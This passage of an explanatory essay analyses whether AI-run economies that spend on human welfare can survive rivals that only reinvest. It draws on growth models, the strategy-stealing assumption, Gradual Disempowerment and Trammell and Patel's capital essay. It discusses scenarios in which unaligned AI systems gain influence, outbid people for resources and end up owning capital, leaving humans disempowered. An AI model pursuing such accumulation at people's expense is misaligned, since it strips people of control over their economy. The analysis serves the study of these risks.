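# Can an AI economy that spends on human welfare survive competition from one that only grows?

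## The question and the ideas it rests on

An economy can consume what it produces, as food, housing, medicine and entertainment, or invest it in further production, as factories, power stations and computers. The balance between the two partly determines how fast the economy grows. Philosophers and AI researchers have applied an old worry about this balance to AI. If AI systems come to run whole economies, a society that keeps spending heavily on its people may fall further each year behind a rival that invests more, and may eventually lose its resources or its independence to that rival.

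A welfare economy is an AI-run state, bloc or firm that spends part of its output on human welfare for its own sake. A growth economy is a rival that reinvests everything it can in further growth. Real states and firms fall somewhere between the two. Consumption is output used for people's benefit rather than put back into production. The growth gap is the difference between the two economies' yearly growth rates, in percentage points. If the growth economy expands by 6% a year and the welfare economy by 4%, the gap is 2 points.

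Household consumption made up 58% of world output in 2023, or about $60 trillion. The share is 69% in the United States on 2026 figures, and in 2024 it was 51% in the European Union and 38% in China. These numbers leave out the schooling and health care that governments provide free, so they understate how much output goes to people.

### Why automation changes the question

Much of the spending on human welfare also supports production. Food and medicine keep workers fit to work, and schooling raises what pupils can later produce. A government that stopped all of this spending to build more factories would soon lack the people to run them. Under full automation, where AI and robots do all productive work, spending on people no longer maintains anything the economy needs, and a rival could reinvest the same resources in growth.

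Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build a wider argument on the same fact in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them. People do this on purpose when they vote, strike and choose what to buy, and without trying because nothing works without their labour. In the United States, wages have taken around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so firms mostly pay people who then decide, as customers, what firms should make. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Rulers needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which, on this account, gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have had to keep their police and soldiers loyal.

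The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends little on taxing its citizens. Such states can be less accountable to the public, and they keep elites and the army loyal by handing out money. This evidence is only suggestive, because an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, and Norway, which was a democracy long before it struck oil, has kept both its elections and its welfare state. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of depending on people is hard to recognise, since nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't depend on them.

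Two dangers follow from Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Leaders who no longer need people may stop wanting to spend on them, and leaders who still want to may lose out to competitors who don't. A welfare economy has by definition escaped the first danger, at least so far, which leaves the second. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why firms and states that keep humans in charge would be slower and more expensive than their rivals, and they expect those rivals to displace them eventually. Their argument is qualitative, and they don't estimate how large the disadvantage would be or when the displacement would happen, though both matter a good deal.

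### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose the growth gap stays constant at *g*, written as a decimal. After *t* years, the ratio of the welfare economy's size to its rival's is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(−*gt*). The ratio halves every 0.693/*g* years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). With a gap of 1 percentage point, it halves every 69 years. With a gap of 15.5 points, which a simple growth model of two fully automated economies can produce, it halves every 4.5 years.

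For two economies that start out equal, the welfare economy's size as a share of its rival's runs as follows:

| Growth gap | Halving time | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69 years | 61% | 37% |
| 3 points | 23 years | 22% | 5% |
| 15.5 points | 4.5 years | 0.04% | 0.00002% |

A head start only delays the point at which a faster-growing rival overtakes a welfare economy. A welfare economy that starts ten times larger than its rival keeps its lead for 230 years if the rival's annual growth rate is 1 percentage point higher, but for only 15 years if it is 15.5 points higher.

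The welfare economy can fall behind its rival and still grow richer. If the two start at the same size and grow at 3% and 4% a year, after a century the welfare economy's output is nineteen times what it was, but less than two-fifths of its rival's. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth, or even gain more, while their share of economic decisions dwindles. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A growth gap alone causes only relative disempowerment. It leads to absolute disempowerment only if the larger economy buys up or seizes something the smaller one cannot do without.

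The table also depends on the gap staying constant. The gap would narrow if the welfare economy cut its consumption or the growth economy began to consume. It would vanish at a growth ceiling, where physical resources run out and neither economy can grow further. The damage from the gap depends on how many halving times pass before the economies reach that ceiling.

### Races that everyone loses, and values that lose on their own

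The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), separates two problems that writers on competition often treat as one. The first is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, the standard example, both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, but neither dares to stop first. Two welfare economies could do the same, each cutting its people's living standards because it fears the other's factories. Everyone in such a race has a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make agreements easier to reach and to trust.

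The other problem, which would remain even if agreements were effortless, is that one side's values may themselves put it at a disadvantage. If the people or machines in charge of a growth economy want growth for its own sake, as some imagined space-settling civilizations do, a pact to slow down offers them nothing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on why the growth economy grows. Leaders who reinvest out of fear, or to save for something they mean to enjoy later, are also made worse off by the race and may be glad to end it. If leaders want expansion itself, the welfare economy is left with defending itself or finding some way to restrain them by force. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such restraint, but is plainly uneasy about it, because a power strong enough to hold down dangerous competitors could also become a tyranny or freeze a society in place.

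Whether good values are a disadvantage depends on an idea that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one that pursues goals people did not intend, and flexible influence is influence that its holders can later use for any purpose they choose.

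The argument behind it, which Christiano takes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, relies on symmetry. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group can do whatever the AI does, no group should expect to end up with less influence than the AI, so people as a whole should expect to keep about 99%. By this reasoning, the welfare economy should invest, trade and arm itself exactly as its rival does, and spend the proceeds on people at the end.

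Christiano examines this assumption and names several ways it can fail. Copying an unaligned AI's strategy requires an equally capable AI that works for its owners, and people may not manage to build one. Some may not try. Others may hand their resources to an AI that seems like a good idea at the time, and whatever values result then gain influence. People may also care less about the far future than their competitors do. Christiano argues that this does limited damage, because although a group that cares partly about the present has less influence in the long run, its competitors gain only a one-time advantage.

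Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, objected in reply to Christiano that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Carlsmith gives more reasons the symmetry could fail. Decent agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail human bodies to protect, or may use resources to keep their values from drifting when a rival would not.

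Suppose a welfare economy starts the same size as its rival, gives 30% of its capital to its people to consume, and from then on reinvests everything it earns. It drops to 70% of its rival's size and stays there. If it instead spends 30% of its income on its people every year, it keeps growing more slowly than its rival, and its relative size falls towards zero. Christiano's reassurance applies only to the one-time disadvantage. But people alive now cannot wait a century to eat, so a society that cares about them has to spend something every year. It cannot spend only once, or postpone consumption until the competition is over, without giving up what makes it a welfare economy.

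### What could keep competition from deciding the outcome

If the welfare economy cannot match its rival's growth, it needs some other protection. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone having decided on it. Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop such a process, and finds it hard to see how anything could stop it if all three are missing.

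A world government could forbid practices that increase wealth or military strength but that people do not want. However, it would have to last, and it might not be benign. The growth economy could itself become the world government, because rapid growth is one route to world conquest. According to Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world GDP from about 1% to about 15%, and a comparable jump from 15% might leave one country with 95%.

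Strong multilateral coordination would let separate states restrain each other without a higher authority. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strength and partly because they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources to match. Nothing prevents the first from using its new resources to demand more. A growth gap makes this worse, since the welfare economy's bargaining position weakens every year whatever the treaty gives it. Assadi discusses deposits that a state would forfeit if it cheated, and machines that rivals would build together to enforce a deal. He also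 describes a 2015 programming contest whose winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that accepted objects with very little fissile material as nuclear weapons.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could ignore how productive farming was until farmers had ships that could reach them. A welfare economy in the same position would not need a treaty or a ruler, and its relative size would hardly matter.

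Inefficient practices survive in the modern world even though it has no world government and only patchy treaties. Assadi raises this objection to his own argument, citing countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that such practices survive only temporarily. Incomes are now far above subsistence, which leaves room for waste, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that are inefficient at any one stage. Both conditions could end if growth runs into physical limits. Those limits would close the growth gap, but they would also give slower kinds of selection time to act.

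Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three factors are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.21, so someone who holds those beliefs should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. These values are only illustrative, and Assadi argues for no particular numbers. The 21% is a minimum because a world government or a treaty might exist and still fail to restrain competition. The estimates apply to a world in which humanity survives and keeps control of its AI, so for a reader who sees a 10% chance of losing either, the figure is 0.9 times 0.21, or about 0.19. Getting the answer below 1% takes something like 0.2 for every factor, which requires a lot of confidence about all three.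 The bound also depends on there being no other way out. If growth gaps are usually small, or close before they do much harm, a welfare economy might last without any of the three.

That is a matter of fact that varies from case to case, and the same three questions apply to each, whether the competitors are firms, states or civilizations:

1. How large is the handicap that comes from spending on people, and how long does it last?
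2. Does falling behind lead to removal, or only to a smaller share?
3. What stopped the process, or could have stopped it?

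## Two automated economies in a growth model

How far a low-saving economy falls behind a high-saving one depends on how quickly extra investment stops raising growth. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, this happens fairly soon. Output comes from capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and technology. Each year the economy invests a fixed share *s* of its output, while some of its capital wears out. With a workforce of fixed size, each additional machine adds less output than the last, but every machine wears out at the same rate. Repairs and replacements eventually take up so much of the investment that capital grows only as fast as technology and the workforce.

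An economy that doubles its saving rate therefore grows faster for some decades, then returns to its old growth rate at a permanently higher level of output. If two economies have the same technology and workforce but save at rates s1 and s2, their relative output settles at

(s1/s2)^(α/(1−α))

where α is capital's share of income, the part of output that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In this model α also measures how much output responds to capital: 1% more capital gives α% more output. The exponent comes from a feedback loop. An economy that saves 1% less ends up with less capital and so loses α% of its output. It then has less output to save from, which costs another α²%, and so on. The losses add up to α/(1−α).

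| Capital's share (α) | Saves 20%, rival saves 40% | Saves 90%, rival saves 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 71% | 95% |
| 2/3 | 25% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.0002% | 14% |

The percentages are the low saver's long-run output as a share of its rival's. At α = 1/3, roughly today's value, a society that saves half as much as its rival still produces 71% as much. At α = 0.9, it produces almost nothing compared with its rival.

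### What automation does to capital's share

Capital's share is low today because machines need people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys what economic models imply if AI removes that need. In the simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so output is *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the stock of capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are their productivities. Labour's share is then *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*). Because machines can build more machines, capital grows faster than the workforce, so labour's share shrinks towards zero and capital's share, α, rises towards 1. The same happens with imperfect substitution, as long as machines can replace workers easily enough that a shortage of workers no longer limits output.

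Capital's share also approaches one in models with different assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation advances through a feedback loop between data and production, and the result holds as long as the returns to extra data don't diminish too fast.

Trammell and Korinek also consider natural resources, which automation cannot multiply. Resources now earn less than 5% of income. If they kept a 5% share after full automation, capital's share would rise from 33% to 95%, and the economy's long-run growth rate would rise more than tenfold. Growth rates would still converge, but only after the low saver had slowly fallen extremely far behind. If technology improves by 1% a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, a low saver covers half the proportional distance to its final position in about 16 years when capital's share is 33%, and in about 55 years when it is 95%. With the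 95% share, the economy grows at 20% a year, so for generations its people could not tell a very large one-time loss from a permanent growth gap.

In the simpler limiting case, α = 1, output is proportional to capital, so investment has no diminishing returns. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this case for an economy that AI has fully automated. They divide production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which supplies the instructions. Once AI can do all the thinking, the supply of instructions grows with the number of computers, and the economy can keep building computers indefinitely. They expect growth of 20–30% a year, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips under Moore's Law. They also test rates from 5% to 40%, and they assume that energy never runs short.

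Growiec and Prettner want to know how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for such growth, and their model has a single planner and no competitor. Adding one takes little extra machinery. Let *r* be the net return, which is what a unit of capital adds to output in a year after wear and tear. Net output is then *rK*, and whatever people don't consume becomes new capital. The growth economy consumes nothing and grows at *r*, here 30% a year. (If technology also improves, *r* itself rises and growth speeds up, but constant growth is enough to show how the handicap works.)

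### Four ways to spend

If an economy that reinvests all its net output grows at *r* = 30% a year, a welfare economy that consumes a fixed tenth of its net output grows at 27%. The gap is 3 points, so the welfare economy's relative size halves every 23 years. Consuming a share *c* always lowers growth by *c* times *r*, so the same share slows growth more in a faster-growing world. At *r* = 5%, consuming a tenth would lower growth by only half a point. At *r* = 30%, an economy that consumed 58% of its net output, household consumption's current share of world output, would trail by 17.4 points and halve in relative size every four years.

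Suppose the welfare economy instead spends the same amount *C* on its people every year, however large the economy becomes. This has the same effect as setting aside a fund of *C*/*r* at the start and spending its returns. The economy reinvests all the returns on the rest of its capital, which therefore grows as fast as the rival's. The welfare economy loses a share *C*/(*rK*) of its relative size, where *K* is its initial capital, and then falls no further behind. If *C* is 6% of initial capital and *r* is 30%, the loss is 20%.

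Christiano argues that caring about the present causes only a one-time disadvantage. Under constant returns, this can be true even if an economy feeds people every year, because yearly spending creates a lasting growth gap only if it grows as fast as the economy.

Consumption can still start too high. If *C* reaches *rK*, the fund takes up all the capital and the economy stops growing. If *C* is higher than that, the economy consumes its capital until none is left. Suppose capital is worth three times a year's output when full automation arrives, and the economy fixes consumption at 58% of that year's output. It then spends about 19% of its capital a year, which reduces its relative size by 64% at *r* = 30% and is unsustainable at *r* = 15%.

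Consumption may grow over time, because people may reasonably expect living standards to rise or because their numbers may increase. If consumption starts at *C* and grows at rate *n*, the loss becomes *C*/((*r* − *n*)*K*). With *C* again at 6% of capital, growth of 4% a year raises the loss from 20% to 23%, and people consume seven times as much after fifty years. Growth of 10% a year raises the loss to 30%, and people consume about 150 times as much after fifty years. The limit is *n* = 24%, where the formula gives a loss of 100%. Consumption then grows as fast as capital, so the economy always consumes a fifth of its net output and grows 6 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival indefinitely.

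Economists would normally look for the welfare optimum, the spending path that gives people the most welfare over time. It depends on the discount rate ρ, the yearly rate at which the planner values later welfare less, and on θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a further unit to them if θ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ = 2.

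Suppose the planner postpones a little consumption by a year. The investment earns *r*, but the proceeds count for less, because they come later and because people will by then be richer. If consumption grows at rate *g*, an extra unit loses value at the rate ρ + θ*g*. The planner cannot improve on the path once this loss equals *r*, so the best growth rate is

*g* = (*r* − ρ)/θ

With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the welfare economy grows at 29%, 1 percentage point slower than its rival. With θ = 2, it grows at 14.5%, 15.5 points slower. That gap would still be 15 points if the planner didn't discount the future at all, because people have little reason to go without for descendants who will be thousands of times richer.

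The size of the handicap therefore depends mainly on θ, which nobody has measured at such incomes. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most estimates, but those estimates come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, far below 30%. At θ = 1.5 the gap would be 10.7 percentage points. At θ = 0.7 the formula gives a growth rate of 41%, more than the economy can achieve, so postponing consumption further always looks worthwhile and no best plan exists. Growiec and Prettner set the growth rate directly in their simulations and don't calculate these gaps. The formula is the textbook solution to the planning problem they start from.

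The optimum also doesn't account for the rival. A planner who knew that falling behind was dangerous would save more, and with a high θ this would sacrifice less welfare than it seems. In the welfare formula that Growiec and Prettner use, welfare has an upper limit when θ = 2, and a person who consumes a hundred times the subsistence minimum already has 99% of it. A welfare economy could let consumption rise to that level and stop there, giving up very little welfare, and its growth gap would eventually close.

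### How long the gap can last

Exponential growth at 30% a year soon meets physical limits. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates how soon by taking present world energy use, about 633 exajoules a year, and calculating the factor by which it can grow before it reaches each limit. If *k* is the natural logarithm of that factor and *r* is the annual growth rate, the limit arrives after *k*/*r* years. The value of *k* is about 9 for all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 10 for the point at which waste heat would boil the planet's surface, and about 31 for the Sun's entire output. If energy use grows at 30% a year, it reaches those limits after roughly 30, 33 and 100 years.

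Trammell and Korinek find a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the world uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the surface. That margin is comfortable at 3% annual growth, which would take 284 years to use it up, but 30% growth would use it up in 28. A society that cares about its people would also have to limit waste heat well before the surface boiled. Nachtrieb and Smith's heat balance implies that waste heat from fusion or other earthbound fuels would warm the planet by about 3°C in under 20 years of 30% growth.

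These dates assume that energy use grows as fast as output. If automated economies become able to produce more from each unit of energy, they will reach the ceiling later, and the faster-growing one will have more time to pull ahead.

If the two economies start equal and reach a ceiling after *k*/*r* years, a growth gap of *g* leaves the welfare economy at e^(−*kg*/*r*) of its rival's size at that point. For an economy that consumes a fixed share *c* of net output, this simplifies to e^(−*kc*), which does not depend on the growth rate *r*, because doubling *r* doubles the gap but halves the time over which it compounds.

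| Spending rule, at *r* = 30% | Relative size at the limit of Earth's sunlight (30 years) | Relative size at the limit of the Sun's output (102 years) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of net output | 40% | 5% |
| Fixed amount, 6% of initial capital | 80% | 80% |
| The same, growing at 4% a year | 77% | 77% |
| Welfare optimum, ρ = 1%, θ = 1 | 74% | 36% |
| Welfare optimum, ρ = 1%, θ = 2 | 0.9% | 0.00001% |

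In the first year, the fixed amount gives people twice as much as a tenth of net output would (6% of capital rather than 3%), yet it leaves the welfare economy in a much stronger position. Later on, it gives people far less. By the time the rival reaches the limit of Earth's sunlight, people who receive a tenth of net output consume about 3,600 times as much as they did at the start.

The table assumes that energy and land go to whichever economy grows into them first. If each economy instead had secure rights to half the sunlight, the slower one would eventually reach the same size as the faster one. If it consumed a tenth of its output, it would fill its half in 34 years, compared with 30 for the economy that only grows. Under the welfare optimum with θ = 2, it would take 63 years.

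Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines cannot replace a fixed resource, the resource takes a growing share of income as machines multiply, and eventually nearly all of it. Capital's share and the exponent in Solow's formula fall back towards zero, so an economy's size depends on how much of the resource it owns and hardly at all on how much it saves. But to catch up, the welfare economy would have to keep its half of the resource until then. In the θ = 2 case, the rival would reach the ceiling at about 110 times the welfare economy's size, and the welfare economy would take more than thirty years after that to catch up.

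### Waiting to consume

A patient welfare economy could also follow the strategy-stealing argument literally, by reinvesting exactly as its rival does and consuming only after growth reaches its ceiling. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible copies a paperclip-making AI until the very end. At the limit of Earth's sunlight, output would be about 9,000 times its starting level, enough to give everyone a very good life from then on.

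The loss falls on people alive before then. A 40-year-old would be 70 when the sunlight limit arrived, and nearly every adult would be dead before the economy had used the whole output of the Sun. An allowance of 0.6% of initial capital, a tenth of the fixed amount above, would keep them from starving in the meantime and reduce the economy's relative size by only 2%. But they would live poorly while the economy grew thousands of times richer. Under the θ = 2 formula, someone kept at twice subsistence has half the greatest possible welfare, while someone at twenty times subsistence has 95%.

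One measure of the stakes is the share of all future discounted welfare that falls before each limit. If welfare were the same every year and the discount rate ρ were 1%, the 30 years before the sunlight limit would hold 26% of it, and the 102 years before the solar limit would hold 64%. At ρ = 5%, the top of Growiec and Prettner's range, the shares are 78% and more than 99%, so a planner with that discount rate would never agree to wait.

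Waiting that long is seldom necessary. Consuming a unit of capital in year *t* reduces the economy's size relative to its rival by e^(*rt*) times less than consuming it at the start, so almost all of the loss comes from the early years. At *r* = 30%, the first ten years account for 95% of the one-off loss from consuming a fixed amount each year. An economy that lived on the small allowance for a decade and then moved up to the full 6% of initial capital would lose about 3% of its relative size instead of 20%. Ten years of austerity would be hard on anyone, particularly the old and the sick, but societies have gone through it in wartime. Only people who want consumption to rise in step with the economy would have to wait for the ceiling.

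The promise to repay people later may also be broken. After ten or thirty years of full automation, the people who went without have no labour to withhold, and the leaders or AI systems in charge may no longer intend to repay them. Reaching a limit to growth on Earth may not end the contest either, if the rival expands into space or turns its output into weapons.

### Whether growth of 30% will come

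Many economists doubt that automation will bring growth of this kind soon, mostly because of bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of essential tasks. Even with unlimited output of every task but one, the remaining task, called a weak link, would limit total output. Weak links protect the welfare economy as long as people still do some of them, because a rival that puts its savings into more machines gains little, and feeding and educating workers remains a productive investment.

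Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American history, using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks industries automated in each year. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at individual tasks. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In their projections, if AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. The numbers are preliminary, and the estimates of past automation are only as reliable as ChatGPT's account of industrial history. But the difference between the two projections shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks to be automated.

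Forecasts for the next few years vary as widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years (reviewed in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026). His estimate falls below 0.53% once he allows for hard-to-learn tasks, which resist automation because they have no clear measure of success. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for 2026 to 2030, from modest to extreme. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. When Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, they saw no sign of the transformation in economic data. They give this limited weight because a takeoff that began with AI doing research would give little warning in the statistics.

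Most of these doubts concern when the bottlenecks will disappear, and a delay would postpone the handicap without making it smaller. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a result by Davidson and colleagues that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek add that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if AI never gets cheaper.

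Human decision-making may be the last bottleneck, and it could slow a welfare economy's growth more than its people's consumption does. Growiec and Prettner treat political, military and managerial decisions as tasks on which the rest of production depends. They calculate that an economy that leaves those decisions to people grows at 1.75% a year, against 20–30% for one that hands them to AI. At the top of that range the gap is 28 points, so the economy that people run halves in relative size every two and a half years, and no spending rule makes up for that. That gap comes from an assumption, however, and Growiec and Prettner don't test intermediate arrangements, such as one in which people make only the largest decisions and leave the rest to AI.

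## Owners and firms competing in one market

Separate states can each keep their own factories and power stations, but owners inside one economy draw on the same pool of assets, earn much the same return, and can sell what they own to each other. In this market, charitable foundations that spend on people and firms that give up profit for their workers or customers compete with owners who only reinvest. Such foundations and firms can disappear without anyone using force, by selling their assets or going bankrupt.

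### The most patient owner

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that when households differ in patience, the most patient eventually own all the capital and the others live at subsistence. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this for households that earn wages but cannot borrow against them.

Suppose two households start with equal capital and have discount rates of 3% and 5%. Roughly speaking, a household saves while the return on capital exceeds its discount rate and runs down its wealth when the return is lower. At a return of 6% both save, and with a fixed workforce the extra capital pushes the return down. Once it drops below 5%, the second household starts to sell, while the first keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. The first household then holds its wealth steady, but the second keeps selling until it has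 no capital left and then lives on its wages.

Full automation removes the wages. If both owners live only on capital and θ = 1 for both (doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit), each spends a share of its wealth equal to its discount rate every year. The impatient owner's wealth then shrinks relative to the other's by 2% a year, whatever return capital earns. If they start with equal wealth, the impatient owner has 12% of the total after 100 years and 2% after 200.

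Whether the impatient owner also becomes poorer depends on the return. At the 30% return used in the constant-returns growth model, its wealth grows by 25% a year and the patient owner's by 27%, so it loses share while becoming very rich. Near a growth ceiling, where the return might fall to 4%, its wealth shrinks by 1% a year, and it has no wage to make up the loss. The same happens to a foundation that spends 5% of its assets on the poor each year.

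An owner can avoid this by never spending more than the return. A slower-growing owner with secure rights to half the world's sunlight would be protected from a rival, but only while it refused to sell those rights.

Ramsey's outcome is also less certain when new households keep arriving. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add households that start with no wealth and find that less patient households can then hold some of the capital permanently. But people who start with nothing need wages to save from, so this finding offers little reassurance under full automation.

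### Patience and accurate beliefs

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked whether markets also favour investors who judge the future correctly. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts their 1992 work, which compared fixed rules for saving and investing. Eventually, all the wealth went to an investor who saved at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and spread those savings across possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

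Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, turned from fixed rules to investors who plan their own consumption. In an economy whose total output has an upper limit, and whose markets are complete, each investor's survival depends on a single number:

survival index = −ρ − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here ρ is the investor's discount rate, *p* is the true probability of each outcome, and *q* is the probability the investor gives it. The sum measures the error in the investor's beliefs and is zero if they are exactly right. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with nothing.

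Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely each year, but one investor puts the chance of a boom at 60%. The belief error is 0.02, which does as much damage as adding 2 percentage points to the investor's discount rate. An accurate investor with a discount rate of 4% therefore outlasts this investor even if this investor's rate is only 3%. An owner who spends on people could make up for that spending by forecasting better than rivals do.

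In complete markets, investors can trade a claim on every possible outcome, which lets them bet against each other's mistakes. Suppose the two investors above have equal wealth and the same discount rate. A claim that pays 1 in a boom then costs 0.55, the average of their beliefs. The optimist thinks this is cheap and buys too many boom claims, while the accurate investor buys slump claims, which cost only 0.45. After one boom and one slump, the optimist's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 49%.

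Without those claims, the mistaken investor can win. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, investors can buy only a single asset. One investor correctly expects the asset to double their money, and another expects it to triple their money. The optimist therefore saves more, and nobody can sell him a bet that he would lose because of his error. The accurate investor's share of the pair's wealth falls from 50% to 2.5% in nine periods. An AI-run owner that greatly overestimates growth could outgrow sensible rivals in the same way, because it would save more.

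The upper limit on output matters too. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists rapid consumption growth among the conditions that can make selection for correct beliefs fail. In a growing economy, survival also depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. An owner with a discount rate of 1% and θ = 2 beats one with a discount rate of 5% and θ = 1 if the economy doesn't grow. At a 30% return, the first owner's consumption grows at 14.5% a year and the second's at 25%. The first owner loses despite being more patient, because its people have enough sooner and it has less reason to keep accumulating.

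### Who inherits an automated economy

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) explains that whenever the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that need no workers remove that limit, and whoever saves most then owns a growing share of all wealth.

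Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Holdings of public shares probably score well over 0.9. The highest income score recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income score would rise to about 0.75, even before differences in saving had any effect.

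Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up owned by those who start richest, save most, bind their heirs to go on saving, and take roughly the amount of risk set by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth. On an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the rule stakes 20% of one's wealth, which then grows by about 2% per bet. If a cautious owner stakes only 5%, growth falls to 0.9% per bet. Owners with people to feed have good reason to be cautious, so they may fall behind even before they spend anything on those people. They probably can't compensate by forecasting better, because Trammell and Patel expect the same AI investment advice to be available to everyone with the same budget.

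Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive global tax on capital. If two owners each earn 30% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its returns, a 3% annual tax on the first owner's capital would stop it from pulling further ahead. The tax has to be global because owners can easily move new investment abroad, so competition between states over taxes would undermine a national version. A global tax would slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. They also want heavier taxes on large inheritances.

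They also suggest requiring every owner to spend a minimum share of wealth each year, which would directly narrow the growth gap. American law already requires foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel call this close to meaningless in an economy where returns are many times higher, since foundations would grow rapidly anyway. But a 5% payout lowers a foundation's growth rate by 5 percentage points at any rate of return, which halves its size relative to a rival that spends nothing every 14 years. A rule that covers charities but exempts private fortunes therefore puts the owners who were already spending on others at a disadvantage.

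The essay drew objections within weeks. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He argues that the debate confuses several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions.

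The most damaging objection for human owners came from a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems to end up owning the capital because fast technological change creates new kinds of assets that an index fund cannot track, and AI systems will know more about those assets than people do. In Blume and Easley's terms, people's beliefs would be permanently in error, and they could lose everything even if they spent no more than their rivals.

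The commenter also doubts that people could vote themselves a share. Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens without economic power might still have leverage if many of them could do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses. He replies that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have a motive to keep its population small and confined.

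### Firms that pay out and firms that retain

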